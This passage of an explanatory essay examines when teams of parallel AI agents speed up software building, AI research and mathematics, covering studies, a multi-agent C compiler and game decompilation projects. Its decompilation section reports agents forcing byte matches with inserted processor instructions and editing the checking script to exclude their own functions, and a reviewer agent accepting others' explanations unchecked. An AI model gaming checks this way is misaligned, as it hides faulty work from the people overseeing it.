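The answer is different for smaller jobs. If the 50 hours of fixes were five independent ten-hour repairs, dividing them among five copies would save time only if the extra delay stayed below 40 hours. Conflicts between repairs to the same code could easily add that much.

SquidAgent is also designed to reduce both kinds of overhead. It forks each worker from the orchestrator's session, so the worker inherits what the orchestrator has read and planned. Before the workers start, the orchestrator writes down shared conventions, such as names, formats and how the parts connect. The agents in the invoice task lacked a convention like "round once, at the end."

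Applying the rule requires estimates, and language models are bad at predicting how long their own work will take. They tend to give the time a person would need. Lin and colleagues found that models are better at predicting how much text they will write. Across 59 tasks, the rank correlation between prediction and outcome was 0.77 for the amount of text and 0.16 for time. SquidAgent therefore measures all work in tokens, the word pieces that models produce. To allow for errors, it divides a layer only if its estimate for one agent is more than 1.9 times its estimate for the team.

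One of the test projects was a mathematics textbook with six chapters and four appendices. The system gave the chapters to separate agents but had one agent write all the appendices, which cited theorems from every chapter and had to match their numbering. When the researchers lowered the threshold so that separate agents wrote the appendices too, output fell from 45–51 words per second to 34–41.

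On nine projects, including games, an online shop and technical documents, SquidAgent finished in 483 seconds on average, while a single agent using the same model in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, took 1,232. SquidAgent was 2.6 times as fast, with similar quality by an AI grader's checklist. The speedup ranged from about 1.3 times on the textbook to 5.2 times on a file-compression program. On three simpler projects designed by other researchers, SquidAgent was about 1.5 times as fast.

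The researchers then removed one feature at a time on four of the projects that had several layers:

| Version | Words per second |
|---|---|
| Full system | 42.9 |
| No conventions in advance, inconsistencies left to the final review | 32.6 |
| Workers start without the orchestrator's session | 30.9 |
| Every layer with several tasks runs in parallel | 29.1 |

Always working in parallel did the most damage, cutting the team's output by a third. This happened even though the agents still had shared context and conventions and the tasks in a layer do not formally depend on one another.

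These projects took minutes and consisted mostly of writing. In a project of several weeks, agents spend much more time running tests and waiting for other programs, and a token count doesn't measure that time. The conventions would also have to cover weeks of later decisions. The basic comparison still applies to a long project, but the time and computation involved would be harder to estimate at the start.

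### Whether teams complete more tasks

A team of agents can be faster than a single agent and still fail more often. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Google and MIT, is the broadest comparison of success rates. It tested 260 combinations of model, task and team structure, comparing a single agent with four kinds of team: one whose members never communicated, one with an orchestrator, one whose members all talked to one another, and one that combined an orchestrator with some direct conversation between members.

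| Type of task | Change in success compared with one agent |
|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57% to +81% |
| Web research | −35% to +9% |
| Office tasks | −11% to +6% |
| Command-line computer tasks | −19% to +2% |
| Fixing faults in software | −15% to −2% |
| Planning in Minecraft | −70% to −39% |

The percentages are relative changes. In financial analysis, the team with an orchestrator raised the success rate from 35% to 63%, a gain of 80.8%. Its members could search company filings, news and other sources separately, while a lone agent had to go through them one at a time and covered less.

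Planning in Minecraft involved little work that could be divided among agents. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the materials and crafted the wall. In a team, an orchestrator assigned the recipe to one agent and had another check which materials were available, although every agent could already see them. Only the third agent did necessary work, and the other two used up part of the team's allowance.

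Kim and colleagues gave teams and single agents the same total amount of computing, so each member of a team could take fewer steps than an agent working alone. This is a fair way to test how best to use a fixed budget, but some of the teams' losses might shrink if each copy got as much computing as the single agent. The study also compared only how many tasks the agents completed, so a team that did worse might still have finished sooner.

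The researchers looked for properties that predict when a team will help. Adding agents tended to lower the success rate on tasks where a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. Their statistical model explained only 37% of the variation in results. It was better at choosing between structures, and picked the best one for 87% of the combinations held back for testing.

Kim and colleagues also report that teams without communication amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, compared with 4.4 for teams with an orchestrator. These figures estimate the extra work that coordination failures caused, not how often the final answer was wrong. Teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as single agents.

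The strongest models in the study were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all from 2025. If the 45% threshold still holds, today's models have less to gain from working in teams on the same tasks, because they complete more of them alone. But they may benefit from teams on harder tasks that no team in the study could complete.

How well a team performs depends a lot on who designs it. Jwalapuram and colleagues compared six systems that design teams automatically with a simpler method, which asks one model the same question five times and takes the most common answer. The simple method usually did at least as well, and some of the automatic teams cost up to ten times as much. The main exception was a set of very hard mathematics problems, on which the teams helped GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

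Many of the automatic designs were simpler than they looked. In half of the 14 final designs from one system, the "team" just gave a model the same prompt three times and combined the answers. In another, a verifier chose among several proposed answers but strongly favoured those listed first, so the later agents' work rarely affected the result.

To check whether the tasks were at fault, the researchers built one that ought to suit a team because it could be split into independent calculations, one for each investor. A model received a long table of share prices and the trades of several investors, and had to work out which investor would reach a profit target first. GPT-5 got 57.0% right with the simple method, and the automatic teams added at most six percentage points. A team the researchers designed by hand reached 96.5% at about the same cost as the simple method.

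In the hand-made design, one agent read the question and set out its structure. Separate agents then extracted the prices and did the sums for each investor. An ordinary program assigned the jobs and compared the final results. GPT-5 could evidently do every part of the task but had lacked a good way to divide it. The same design did not help GPT-4o, which made too many mistakes in the individual steps. Good division therefore cannot make up for copies that fail at those steps. The researchers could divide this task so well because they had invented it.

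The November study by Lyu and colleagues used newer models on larger jobs. Agents had to build whole programs from a description, and a main agent could hand parts to as many as 20 helpers at once. On randomly chosen programs, using helpers raised the hidden-test pass rate by about one to five percentage points but cost 2.6 to 3.8 times as much. For the same money, a single agent did at least as well.

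Helpers improved results more on hard programs, but often for a reason unrelated to dividing the work. One hard task was to rebuild a database tool, with a working copy of the original available for comparison. A single GPT-5.6 Sol agent stopped with a program that passed 47% of the hidden tests, while with helpers the program passed 77%. Adding one instruction, to explore the original thoroughly before starting, raised the single agent's score to 75%, so it had been able to do better alone but had stopped checking too soon. The newer GPT-6.1 Sol reached 88% alone, and helpers added only two points.

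When the researchers made agents keep working on three hard programs for up to 20 hours of agent time, teams usually overtook single agents towards the end, even at equal cost. The teams had split their code into more files and shorter functions, which may have made it easier to keep improving. On one program, the single agent put nearly all its code in one file and finished clearly behind the team. Where the single agent had divided its code into modules, the team led only slightly or lost. In some runs, connections between the modules broke and the team lost its advantage.

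## Software systems built by teams of agents

In 2026, some teams of agents worked for weeks or months on programs much larger than those in the study by Lyu and colleagues. Two accounts are detailed enough to show which parts of the work could be divided among copies. One team wrote a compiler, and the other reconstructed the source code of a video game.

### Sixteen copies write a C compiler

A compiler translates the code that programmers write into instructions that a processor can run. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, by Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini, describes how 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler for the programming language C in early 2026. Carlini wanted a compiler that could build the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Working without internet access, the copies wrote about 100,000 lines of code in two weeks, over nearly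 2,000 sessions, for just under $20,000.

If all 16 copies ran day and night, they worked about 5,400 hours in total, an average of less than three hours per session. One copy would take more than seven months to work that many hours. The team was less than 16 times as fast as one copy, because the copies spent some of their time interfering with one another's work. Carlini did not report a run with a single copy for comparison.

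Each session started with no memory of earlier ones, so the copy first read the notes that others had left about the state of the project. It then chose a task and claimed it by adding a text file to a shared folder. If two copies claimed the same task, the shared code repository rejected the second claim, and that copy chose another task. When a copy finished, it merged its changes with everyone else's and removed its claim, and a new session began. The team had no orchestrator, and the copies did not message one another. Each claim covered a single task, whereas the lock that held up Cursor's first team covered a file that every agent needed.

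Carlini put most of his own effort into the tests. At first, hundreds of them failed for different reasons, so each copy could pick a different failure and fix it. Once the compiler passed 99% of the tests, each copy worked on getting a different open-source program, such as the database SQLite, to compile.

Running every test after every change would have taken too long, so a copy could run a sample of 1% or 10% instead. Each copy's sample stayed the same from run to run, which let the copy notice when a change broke something that had worked. The samples differed between copies, so together they covered all the tests.

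### How a reference compiler divided up the Linux kernel

This progress stopped when the copies tried to build the kernel, a single program made from thousands of files that all have to work together. Every copy that tried hit the same bug, fixed it, and then overwrote the other copies' fixes, so sixteen copies were no more useful than one.

The copies already had a checker of sorts, since a kernel either works or doesn't. But a failed build did not show which of the thousands of files the compiler had translated wrongly. Carlini solved this with GCC, a long-established compiler that already builds Linux correctly. The new procedure had four steps:

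1. The test program picked a random set of kernel files for the new compiler to translate.
2. GCC translated all the other files, which were most of the kernel.
3. If the resulting kernel worked, the fault was not in the chosen files.
4. If the kernel failed, GCC took over some of the chosen files and the copy built the kernel again, narrowing down where the fault was.

Because the sets were random, different copies usually found different faults. harshanu.space's *CCC vs GCC* (2026), an independent test of the finished compiler, counted 2,844 C files in the version of the kernel it used. Suppose the new compiler mistranslates 100 of them. A random set of 28 files contains about one of these on average, so two copies seldom work on the same bad file. If a set contains one bad file, a copy can find it in about five more builds by halving the set each time.

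GCC showed whether a result was right, and it also supplied working versions of every file that a copy was not testing. Each copy could therefore work as though the rest of the project were finished.

The procedure was less suited to faults that appeared only when the new compiler compiled both files in a particular pair. Each file worked if GCC compiled the other. A random 1% of the files contains both members of a given pair only once in 10,000 tries, and 2,844 files form about four million pairs. Larger sets contain more pairs, but while many other faults remain, they also fail for several reasons at once, so faults in pairs tend to be found late. Carlini also needed delta debugging, which reduces a failing combination until only the parts that cause the failure remain.

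### Where more copies stopped helping

The finished compiler could build Linux for three processor families, as well as SQLite and the video game Doom. But new features and bug fixes kept breaking parts that had worked. Near the end, Carlini added stricter automatic tests to block such changes. Even so, attempts to remove the compiler's remaining limitations only partly succeeded.

One of these limitations was the size of the code the new compiler produced. PCs with x86 processors start up in an old 16-bit mode, and Linux allows at most 32 kilobytes for the code that runs in it. The compiler could produce correct code for this mode, but that code took up more than 60 kilobytes, so the compiler relies on GCC for this part of the job. Sampling files at random does not help here, because the problem is the total size of the code rather than a fault in any one file.

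The programs it compiled were also slow. In harshanu.space's test, SQLite built with the new compiler gave correct answers but took two hours and six minutes to run a set of database operations. SQLite built with GCC, with optimisations turned off, took about ten seconds, so the new version was 737 times slower. A single operation accounted for all but about two minutes of the longer run, and some simple operations took less than twice as long as they did with GCC.

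According to harshanu.space, the main cause of the slowdown is that the compiler keeps almost all variables in memory instead of in the processor's much faster registers. In a separate small test, code with many variables ran about four times slower than GCC's unoptimised version. That is a serious weakness, but it can hardly explain an operation that ran 158,000 times slower. Using registers better would change the compiler's output for almost every program, so a team could not fix the problem one program at a time and would have to retest everything afterwards. Carlini had assigned one copy to make the compiled code more efficient.

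Harshanu.space also tried to build the kernel. The new compiler translated all 2,844 files without an error, but linking them into one program failed with about 40,784 errors. Carlini had warned that the compiler's own tools for the final steps were still buggy. The published demonstration used GCC's tools for those steps, which may explain why that build worked.

All those errors followed just two patterns. If each pattern has a single cause, a project with 40,784 failed tests needs only two repairs, which is too little work for thousands of copies. The number of independent faults limits how many copies can help, and nobody knows that number until someone has investigated the failures.

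Reviewers who read the code found it tidy but shaped by its tests. Shape of Code's *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler* (2026), by an experienced compiler writer, calls it surprisingly well organised. But the compiler accepts many invalid programs that it should reject, and its code for one standard optimisation had no effect in the reviewer's tests. Checking that compiled programs give the right answers would not reveal either problem. Lattner, who built the widely used compiler Clang, concludes in *The Claude C Compiler* (2026) that several design choices were aimed at passing tests and that the compiler will not work well far beyond them.

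### Rebuilding video games one function at a time

Publishers usually sell a game only as a compiled program. Hobbyists who want to modify it or run it on another machine sometimes reconstruct the source code, a process called decompilation. In the strictest form, *matching decompilation*, they work on one function (a short piece of a program that does one job) at a time. They write new code for the function, compile it with the compiler the original developers used, and compare the result with the original byte by byte.

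This task is close to ideal for many copies because every function has a reliable checker, and a copy can test its function without waiting for the others. The original game also fixes how the functions connect, so the copies don't have to agree on interfaces.

Before AI, a matching decompilation of a moderately large game took several active contributors years, according to the administrator of decomp.dev, a website that tracked such projects. Koebler (2026) reports in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* that the site announced its closure in October because AI had made most of that collaboration unnecessary. Lewis explains in *The Unexpected Effectiveness of One-Shot Decompilation with Claude* that the main constraint had usually been the time of a handful of experts.

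Chris Lewis was decompiling *Snowboard Kids 2*, a Nintendo 64 game. Willison reports that the share of matched code rose from 20% to 25% between early September and mid-November 2025. Lewis then switched to Claude Opus 4.5 and let it run unattended, starting with the easiest functions, and the share reached 45% by 2 December.

*The Long Tail of LLM-Assisted Decompilation* (Lewis, 2026) describes how progress slowed at 58% and then stalled at about 75%, when only hard functions remained. In *Can LLMs Really Do Matching Decompilation*, gambiconf tested an automated system on 60 functions from two projects and matched 74% of them. Plenty of the remaining work could still be split among parallel copies, but it was too hard for them.

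The functions also depended weakly on one another. Claude solved a function more easily when it had a similar, solved function as an example, and Lewis got past the first stall partly by choosing functions that resembled solved ones. If a thousand copies had started on a thousand functions at the same moment, none would have had these examples. Each copy could still have started, but it would have been less likely to succeed.

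### Three months on one game

*500+ Billion Tokens Later* (Heumann, 2026) describes a much larger project, in which a group of hobbyists used AI agents to reconstruct a popular first-person shooter. Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens* identifies the game as *Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2* (2009).

For the first month, three agents rewrote the code and a fourth reviewed it. Each source file was a separate job, and the agents posted to a shared chat channel. They finished about 80% of the game, which could start, display its menu and load maps.

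The code was easy to read but often wrong. Agents had invented some of the game's logic, left out other parts and chosen wrong data types. They had also replaced simple lookups of the game's settings with a method that was orders of magnitude slower. The reviewer missed much of this because Heumann's group had never defined what counted as correct. It also tended to accept the explanations other agents had written beside their changes instead of checking the original game.

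The group then introduced byte-by-byte matching. CodeReport Global's *AI Agent Code Verification* (2026) reports that some agents inserted low-level processor instructions into their code to force a match, and some edited the checking script to leave out their own functions. The group later moved the check into an automatic build system and protected the script from changes.

After three months, 99% of the game's functions were present and 83% matched the original exactly. Heumann reported that the game was fully playable. The 83% may understate how much of the code is correct, because a function that behaves correctly can fail the comparison due to small variations in the compiler's output.

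The project also shows that an agent's poor memory can matter less when a task divides into independent parts. Heumann found that agents lost focus as their working memory filled up, moving to a new function before finishing the last or closing jobs without checking them. The group cleared old material when the memory was 42% full, instead of the usual 90%, and used a program to remind the agents every hour to reread their instructions. Clearing the memory did little harm because work on one function rarely depended on the one before it. An agent designing a new system would probably need to remember many more of its earlier decisions.

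It is unclear how much the number of agents mattered, because the models and the checking method also changed during the three months. The team began with four agents, and TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* describes 17. TechSpot adds that many of the games in the news build on five or six years of volunteer work, with AI finishing the last part.

Quality also fell where there was no original to compare the work with. The administrator of decomp.dev complained that people were using AI to release barely working ports, which are versions of a game that run on a new machine. Matching each function to the old game does not test whether a port works well.

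### What makes a program easy to divide

At first, Heumann's agents had separate jobs but no reliable way to check them, while Carlini's copies could detect that the kernel had failed but had no separate jobs. Using an existing program as a reference solved both problems.

A reference can help even when the new program is not meant to be an exact copy. In *Kuna*, Basque (2026) describes a decompilation tool for which a language model wrote nearly every line of code. The model studied examples where the tool did worse than IDA Pro, the leading commercial product, and revised the code. By July, the tool perfectly reconstructed the structure of 44.4% of functions in a benchmark, compared with 45.7% for IDA Pro. It also reproduced more than 20 features of an older tool that had taken Basque and other researchers years to design.

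A team building a new kind of program has no such reference. It must write its own tests and decide how the parts connect, so the speed of these projects is a poor guide to how quickly copies could build an unfamiliar program of the same size.

The compiler team also benefited from an established design. Lattner found that the first major set of changes laid out the basic architecture, which followed the sequence of stages that universities teach and existing compilers use. Later copies could improve one stage knowing roughly what input it would receive and what output the next stage would need. Carlini had also specified a few design features in advance.

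The design took little of the two weeks, but it was serial, like the specification in the example project. Design mistakes that spoil later work are probably a larger risk for software without a textbook design.

assay's *Agent Refactor Reporting* gives some evidence on why clear boundaries help. The researchers took finished reorganisations of a company's code and removed one check that the old code had performed. They gave agents the result, along with a record of the session that had supposedly written and approved it, and counted how often the agents put the missing check back.

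| Change the agents examined | Missing check restored |
|---|---|
| Code moved to new modules | 36 of 36 |
| Rewrite with one matching rule for each old check | 11 of 11 |
| Rewrite of 693 lines | 2 of 17 |
| Rewrite of 2,782 lines | 8 of 74 |

When each old piece had a visible counterpart, an agent could compare them one pair at a time, and several copies could have shared the work. In the other rewrites, the agent had to understand what the old code did as a whole and search all of the new code for that behaviour. The study does not rule out other differences between the changes as the cause. The last row covers 12 models, so the problem was not confined to one.

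### The same projects with better models

Better models might remove many of these limits. Carlini gave the compiler project to successive versions of Claude. The earlier Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but could not compile any large real program, and Opus 4.6 produced one that could compile Linux. As the models improved, the remaining problems increasingly concerned the whole program instead of single features.

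Part of the improvement may have come from Carlini. *Re: Analysis on Anthropic's LLM generated C compiler* (2026), a post in an online discussion among compiler specialists, points out that the later prompts presumably drew on experience from the earlier attempts. InfoQ's *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* quotes a similar objection, that a human engineer had to keep redesigning the tests and find a way forward when all 16 copies were stuck. Carlini also came up with the idea of mixing in GCC's output, which the kernel work depended on.

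Models have also improved a great deal since Opus 4.6, especially at hard tasks that a computer can check. SRE-Bench tests how well agents can work out what compiled programs do. Its 19 programs average about 17,000 lines, and experts wrote them from scratch so that models could not have seen the code in training. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol fully solved 55.9% of the challenges in one attempt, while GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% in one attempt and 99.2% within four, according to *Frontier AI can now reverse-engineer software binaries* (Popular AI, 2026).

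The exact scores depend on how the test is run. *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (Zhang, 2026), for example, reports only 31.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But the gain between the two models is large, and today's best models may well match many of the functions that Lewis's agents could not match in February.

A stronger model does not change the order of the steps. The team still needs a design before it can divide the work, and it cannot measure the whole program's speed until the parts run together. A stronger model can finish these steps faster and make fewer mistakes that force the team to repeat them. It may also need less help, as GPT-6.1 Sol did with the database tool in the study by Lyu and colleagues.

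People are also still involved in the work. In mid-2026, wrenchatwork's *The Sol/Fable Leap* described rebuilding two programs that its author rebuilds with every major new model. The new models coordinated other agents well, and each hour of the author's time produced far more software than before, but the author still spent roughly 100 hours directing them.

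## Serial and parallel work in research programmes

Researchers can seldom plan as far ahead as a software team, which usually knows at the start what its program should do. The result of one experiment determines which experiment is worth running next, so the dependency graph of a research programme grows as the work goes on, and nobody can calculate its critical path in advance. How much extra copies help depends on what the researchers are waiting for, such as a training run, a laboratory test or an idea.

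### What has to wait in AI research

AI research contains two kinds of chain, one inside each training run and one that leads from experiment to experiment.

In each step of a training run, a program shows the model a batch of data, works out how to change the weights to reduce the model's errors, and changes them. The next step starts from the new weights, so it can't begin until the previous one is complete. A run of 100,000 steps that take 20 seconds each lasts about 23 days. Developers can use more chips to process a larger batch in each step, which reduces the number of steps needed, but beyond a certain batch size the reduction becomes small. AI copies that watch the run can stop it early if it goes wrong, but they can't speed it up by thinking.

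The second chain is the whole research process, which OpenAI describes as designing an improvement, writing evaluations, building the software to test the improvement at scale, catching bugs, and adding successful ideas to a main training run. A failure at any stage can hold up everything else. Many copies can share the work within a stage, for example by each writing a different evaluation. But researchers often can't choose the next improvement well until they know how the last one did.

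Experiments that don't depend on one another can run at the same time if there are enough chips. Otherwise, some have to wait, and extra copies that think of more experiments only lengthen the queue.

### A company with 900 times the labour

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports March 2024 interviews with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine that 30 AI copies had replaced each person at their company. Each copy had that person's skills and thought 30 times as fast, so the company had 900 times as much labour. In this scenario, computing power for experiments kept growing at its recent rate, and the copies ran on extra chips.

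Each researcher picked a past project that had taken at least a month and estimated how much faster the imagined company would have finished it. They then estimated how quickly the company would make several years of ordinary progress.

| Researcher | Speedup of one past project | Speedup of overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 times | 1.5 times for 3 years' worth, 2 to 2.5 for 10, 3 for 30 |
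| 2 | 2 to 10 times | 3.3 times for 5 years' worth |
| 3 | 8 to 11 times, possibly far more | 20 times for 60 years' worth |
| 4 | 10 times | 10 times for 3 years' worth, 2.5 to 3.3 for 10 |
| 5 | No estimate | 3 times for 3 years' worth, 5 to 10 for 10 |

Even the highest estimate of overall progress is far below 900. If thinking took no time, a project speedup of 1.5 would mean that two-thirds of the original time went on things that thinking can't shorten, compared with a tenth for a speedup of 10.

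Most of the researchers named the running time of experiments as the main constraint. One said that experiments were already queuing for computing power, so extra labour would not bring an enormous speedup. The interviewers then asked how much the copies could gain by using the same chips better:

| Change | Lowest figure | Highest figure |
|---|---|---|
| No experiment ever has a bug | 5% faster | 2 to 5 times |
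| Better-designed experiments | 10% to 15% faster | 2 to 5 times |
| Smaller experiments wherever possible | 5% faster | 10 times |
| Better allocation of people and computers | 5% faster | 10 to 100 times |

The last row refers to a whole project and the others only to its experiments.

Researchers disagree about bugs partly because they disagree about what counts as one. An experiment can run perfectly and still answer a misguided question, and one researcher thought avoiding such mistakes would save a lot of time. On experiment design, one researcher argued that many people already choose experiments well and that noisy results limit how much better anyone could choose. Another thought a few experiments probably produce most of the value, and that AI copies might pick more of those.

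Small experiments suit many AI copies because human coding time usually limits them more than run time does. But some methods work only at a large scale. One researcher gave the example of training a model on human feedback, which works with GPT-3 but might not improve the much smaller GPT-1 or GPT-2. A team that tested the method only on small models might wrongly discard it, so some large runs have to stay on the critical path.

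The table also shows that Researcher 4 expected the speedup to shrink over time, while Researcher 5 expected it to grow. One of the five argued that the readily available improvements would run out unless computing power grew too. Another expected a new approach as important as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and thought that abundant labour would greatly speed up the search for it.

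The sample is small and biased, as Forethought acknowledges, because it consists of five people from the interviewers' own professional networks. A more serious weakness for judging the value of extra copies is that the scenario makes the copies faster as well as more numerous, so it can't show what 900 copies working at a human pace would achieve. They would probably achieve much less, since Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated that faster researchers would add more than extra ones. One interviewee also worried that the copies would create work for each other, such as code review.

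The copies would have more to do in AI research that needs few chips. They could look for better prompts and better software for running agents, or make many specialised models through fine-tuning, a short period of extra training. One researcher said a shortage of talented people limits fine-tuning more than a shortage of computing power does.

### Which research tasks OpenAI's agents complete

The interviews concerned a hypothetical workforce, but OpenAI has since measured how real agents perform. Its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) notes that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, so better agents may not explain the whole increase.

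The success rate also depends on the type of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing code for running finished models. Monitoring is easy to divide among copies because a separate copy can watch each run. Code for running models has to fit into a large existing system and run fast, which may be why agents fail at it more often. Better monitoring saves time only by catching bad runs early, and doesn't make a healthy run finish sooner.

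At a 46% success rate per task, the agents would complete a chain of ten dependent tasks unaided about once in 2,400 attempts, assuming their failures were independent. In practice, people intervene. OpenAI found earlier in 2026 that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one intervention.

Many agents can still work at once when people are there to correct them. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. More than two-thirds of researchers averaged a daily peak of at least four agents running at once.

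People still make most of the decisions about what to try. In August, high-level planning made up a very small part of what the agents wrote. Researchers interviewed for OpenAI's November report complained about the agents' judgment and credited people with the ideas they discussed from GPT-6 Astra's development. But they said OpenAI's coding agent had helped produce key ideas for training that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

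OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their agents. The median answer was 40% of their team's staff or 30% of its computing power. The lower figure for computing power fits the view that it is scarcer than staff, although answers to a hypothetical question are weak evidence.

The best outside estimate of how much AI speeds up research comes from METR, which found that Anthropic's models had been improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. However, the estimate is not based on a controlled experiment, and progress on clearly defined tasks may not carry over to research with less clear goals.

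### Why a six-week training delay might cost only days

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large amount of data. Amodei said Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights (StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). He called the delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

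Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, the group behind "AI 2027", expect the delay to make little difference to when dangerous capabilities arrive. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports that in the group's model the delay postpones them by a median of two to three days, which Lifland thinks is a slight underestimate.

If the training run were on the critical path and nothing else changed, a 42-day delay would set back everything after it by 42 days. Slack might explain the much smaller figure, if something else, such as a late delivery of chips, would have held up the run until January anyway. But slack would have to cover about 40 of the 42 days, and Amodei described the delay as substantial, which suggests that Anthropic was not waiting for anything of that kind.

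A better explanation is that Anthropic did not stop its other research, as Lifland points out. While the training run is delayed, researchers can run smaller experiments and improve their training methods, which they would have had to do eventually. Suppose the improved methods let a 90-day run reach the same quality in 60 days. The finished model would arrive 12 days late instead of 42, and later models would benefit from the methods too. Anthropic's next model could therefore be weeks late while capabilities that depend on several further rounds of research arrive almost on time.

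A company can quickly move its chips to other work, as OpenAI did in August. After early evidence that Astra might have critical hacking abilities, OpenAI restricted work on that model to more secure environments. In the following week, the chips allocated to reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the fall. These figures show that the chips stayed in use, but they don't measure whether the replacement work was equally useful.

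A shorter delay can slow research more if it applies to every model. Amodei has proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model in their own AI research, and Anthropic has committed to a 14-day version. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested this in the AI Futures Project's model. In that model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The waits add up because each new model helps to build the next, but they add up slowly because researchers carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

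A limit on the computing power used to make models more capable is harder to work around, because a company can't move the chips from a delayed run to other research of the same kind. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that companies could delay an intelligence explosion by a year if they capped this use at 15% of their computing power from January 2027.

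All these estimates come from the same group of forecasters or from its model, so one wrong assumption could affect all of them. However, the five interviewed researchers, like the forecasters, considered computing power for experiments a major constraint.

### Hundreds of mathematical results at once

Mathematics needs no training runs or laboratories, so it shows more directly what copies can do by thinking. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 372 results that solve open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science or make substantial progress on them. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), almost every result came from a single agent given a single prompt. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* adds that the average result used about as much computing as three hours of thinking in ChatGPT Pro.

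The number of results reflects the breadth of the work, since most of these problems can be solved without waiting for the others. If three hours of computing took three hours of real time, one copy would need about 46 days to produce all the results one after another. With one copy per problem, all the results would be ready when the slowest copy finished. Failed attempts would require more computing but wouldn't necessarily lengthen the wait.

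Each result also required some depth, because the agent had to find an argument that specialists had not found. That depth came from one agent's reasoning, and running hundreds of other copies on different problems did not add to it.

A month earlier, OpenAI had used 10,000 agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations that describe flowing fluids, at a cost of millions of dollars in computing power. This is better evidence that a large team can complete a long chain of dependent steps. However, we can't tell from the number of agents how they helped. They could have divided one long argument among themselves, or tried thousands of approaches until one worked. In the second case, the successful argument might have been short enough for a single agent. Measuring how much time the other agents saved would require a run with fewer agents.

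The mathematician Terence Tao expects more mathematics to be done in parallel. Willison (2026) quotes an article about Tao's idea of "big mathematics", in which large groups of people and machines would divide up complex problems, with AI doing most of the technical work and people the creative parts. But someone has to decide where to divide a problem. Anthropic's agents could use a published proof of Fermat's Last Theorem as a guide to the intermediate statements they needed. For an open problem, finding those statements may be the hardest step, and a false one could waste the work of every copy that relies on it.

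Errors can also spread between results that look separate. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the October release, because a sign error had undermined an argument and the work that depended on it. OpenAI revised 14 others the same day. The company had translated many of the proofs into Lean, so a computer could check their logic without waiting for a human reader.

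Mathematicians can't use Lean to find out which results contain important new ideas, and Scientific American predicted that finding out would take them months. Their reading time is on the critical path if people choose the next problems on the basis of those ideas, but AI systems that choose the next problems themselves can start work much sooner.

### More hypotheses than laboratories can test

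In laboratory science, AI copies could produce hypotheses faster than anyone can test them, so the bottleneck would move from thinking of ideas to testing them.

Suppose a laboratory can test ten hypotheses a month and its staff think of twelve, so the backlog grows by two a month. If AI doubles the number of ideas to 24, the laboratory still tests ten and the backlog grows by 14 a month.

Extra copies can still help by choosing which ten hypotheses to test each month. If one hypothesis in 20 is correct, the laboratory finds a correct one every two months. If copies can rank the hypotheses well enough that one in five of those tested is correct, it finds two a month, a fourfold increase with the same equipment. This works only if existing knowledge helps predict which hypotheses are likely to be correct. Ranking also doesn't speed up individual tests, such as one that needs cells to grow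 for two weeks.

One researcher Forethought interviewed expected slow testing to hold up robotics, protein folding and the control of fusion reactors, where progress requires real-world data. The researcher thought the best use of abundant AI labour might be to speed up that feedback, for example by designing laboratories very different from those people use. Better laboratories could shorten every later experiment, but only once they were built.

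### Soares's argument about serial time

Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, is partly experimental and partly theoretical. In 2022, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long worked on the theory, argued that the theoretical part contains long chains of dependent steps that extra researchers can't shorten.

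Soares illustrated this with a toy model in which alignment takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 divide into pieces that take five years each, and people can work on all the pieces at once. The other 100 form four chunks that each take 25 consecutive years.

The critical path is 25 years. Forty people could finish in that time if four took the long chunks and the other 36 each completed five short pieces. Forty thousand people would also need 25 years, so the greatest possible speedup over a single researcher is 1,000/25, or 40. Using the long chunks' share of the work, 0.1, as the serial share in Amdahl's formula would give a ceiling of 10. That is too low because the four chunks can proceed side by side.

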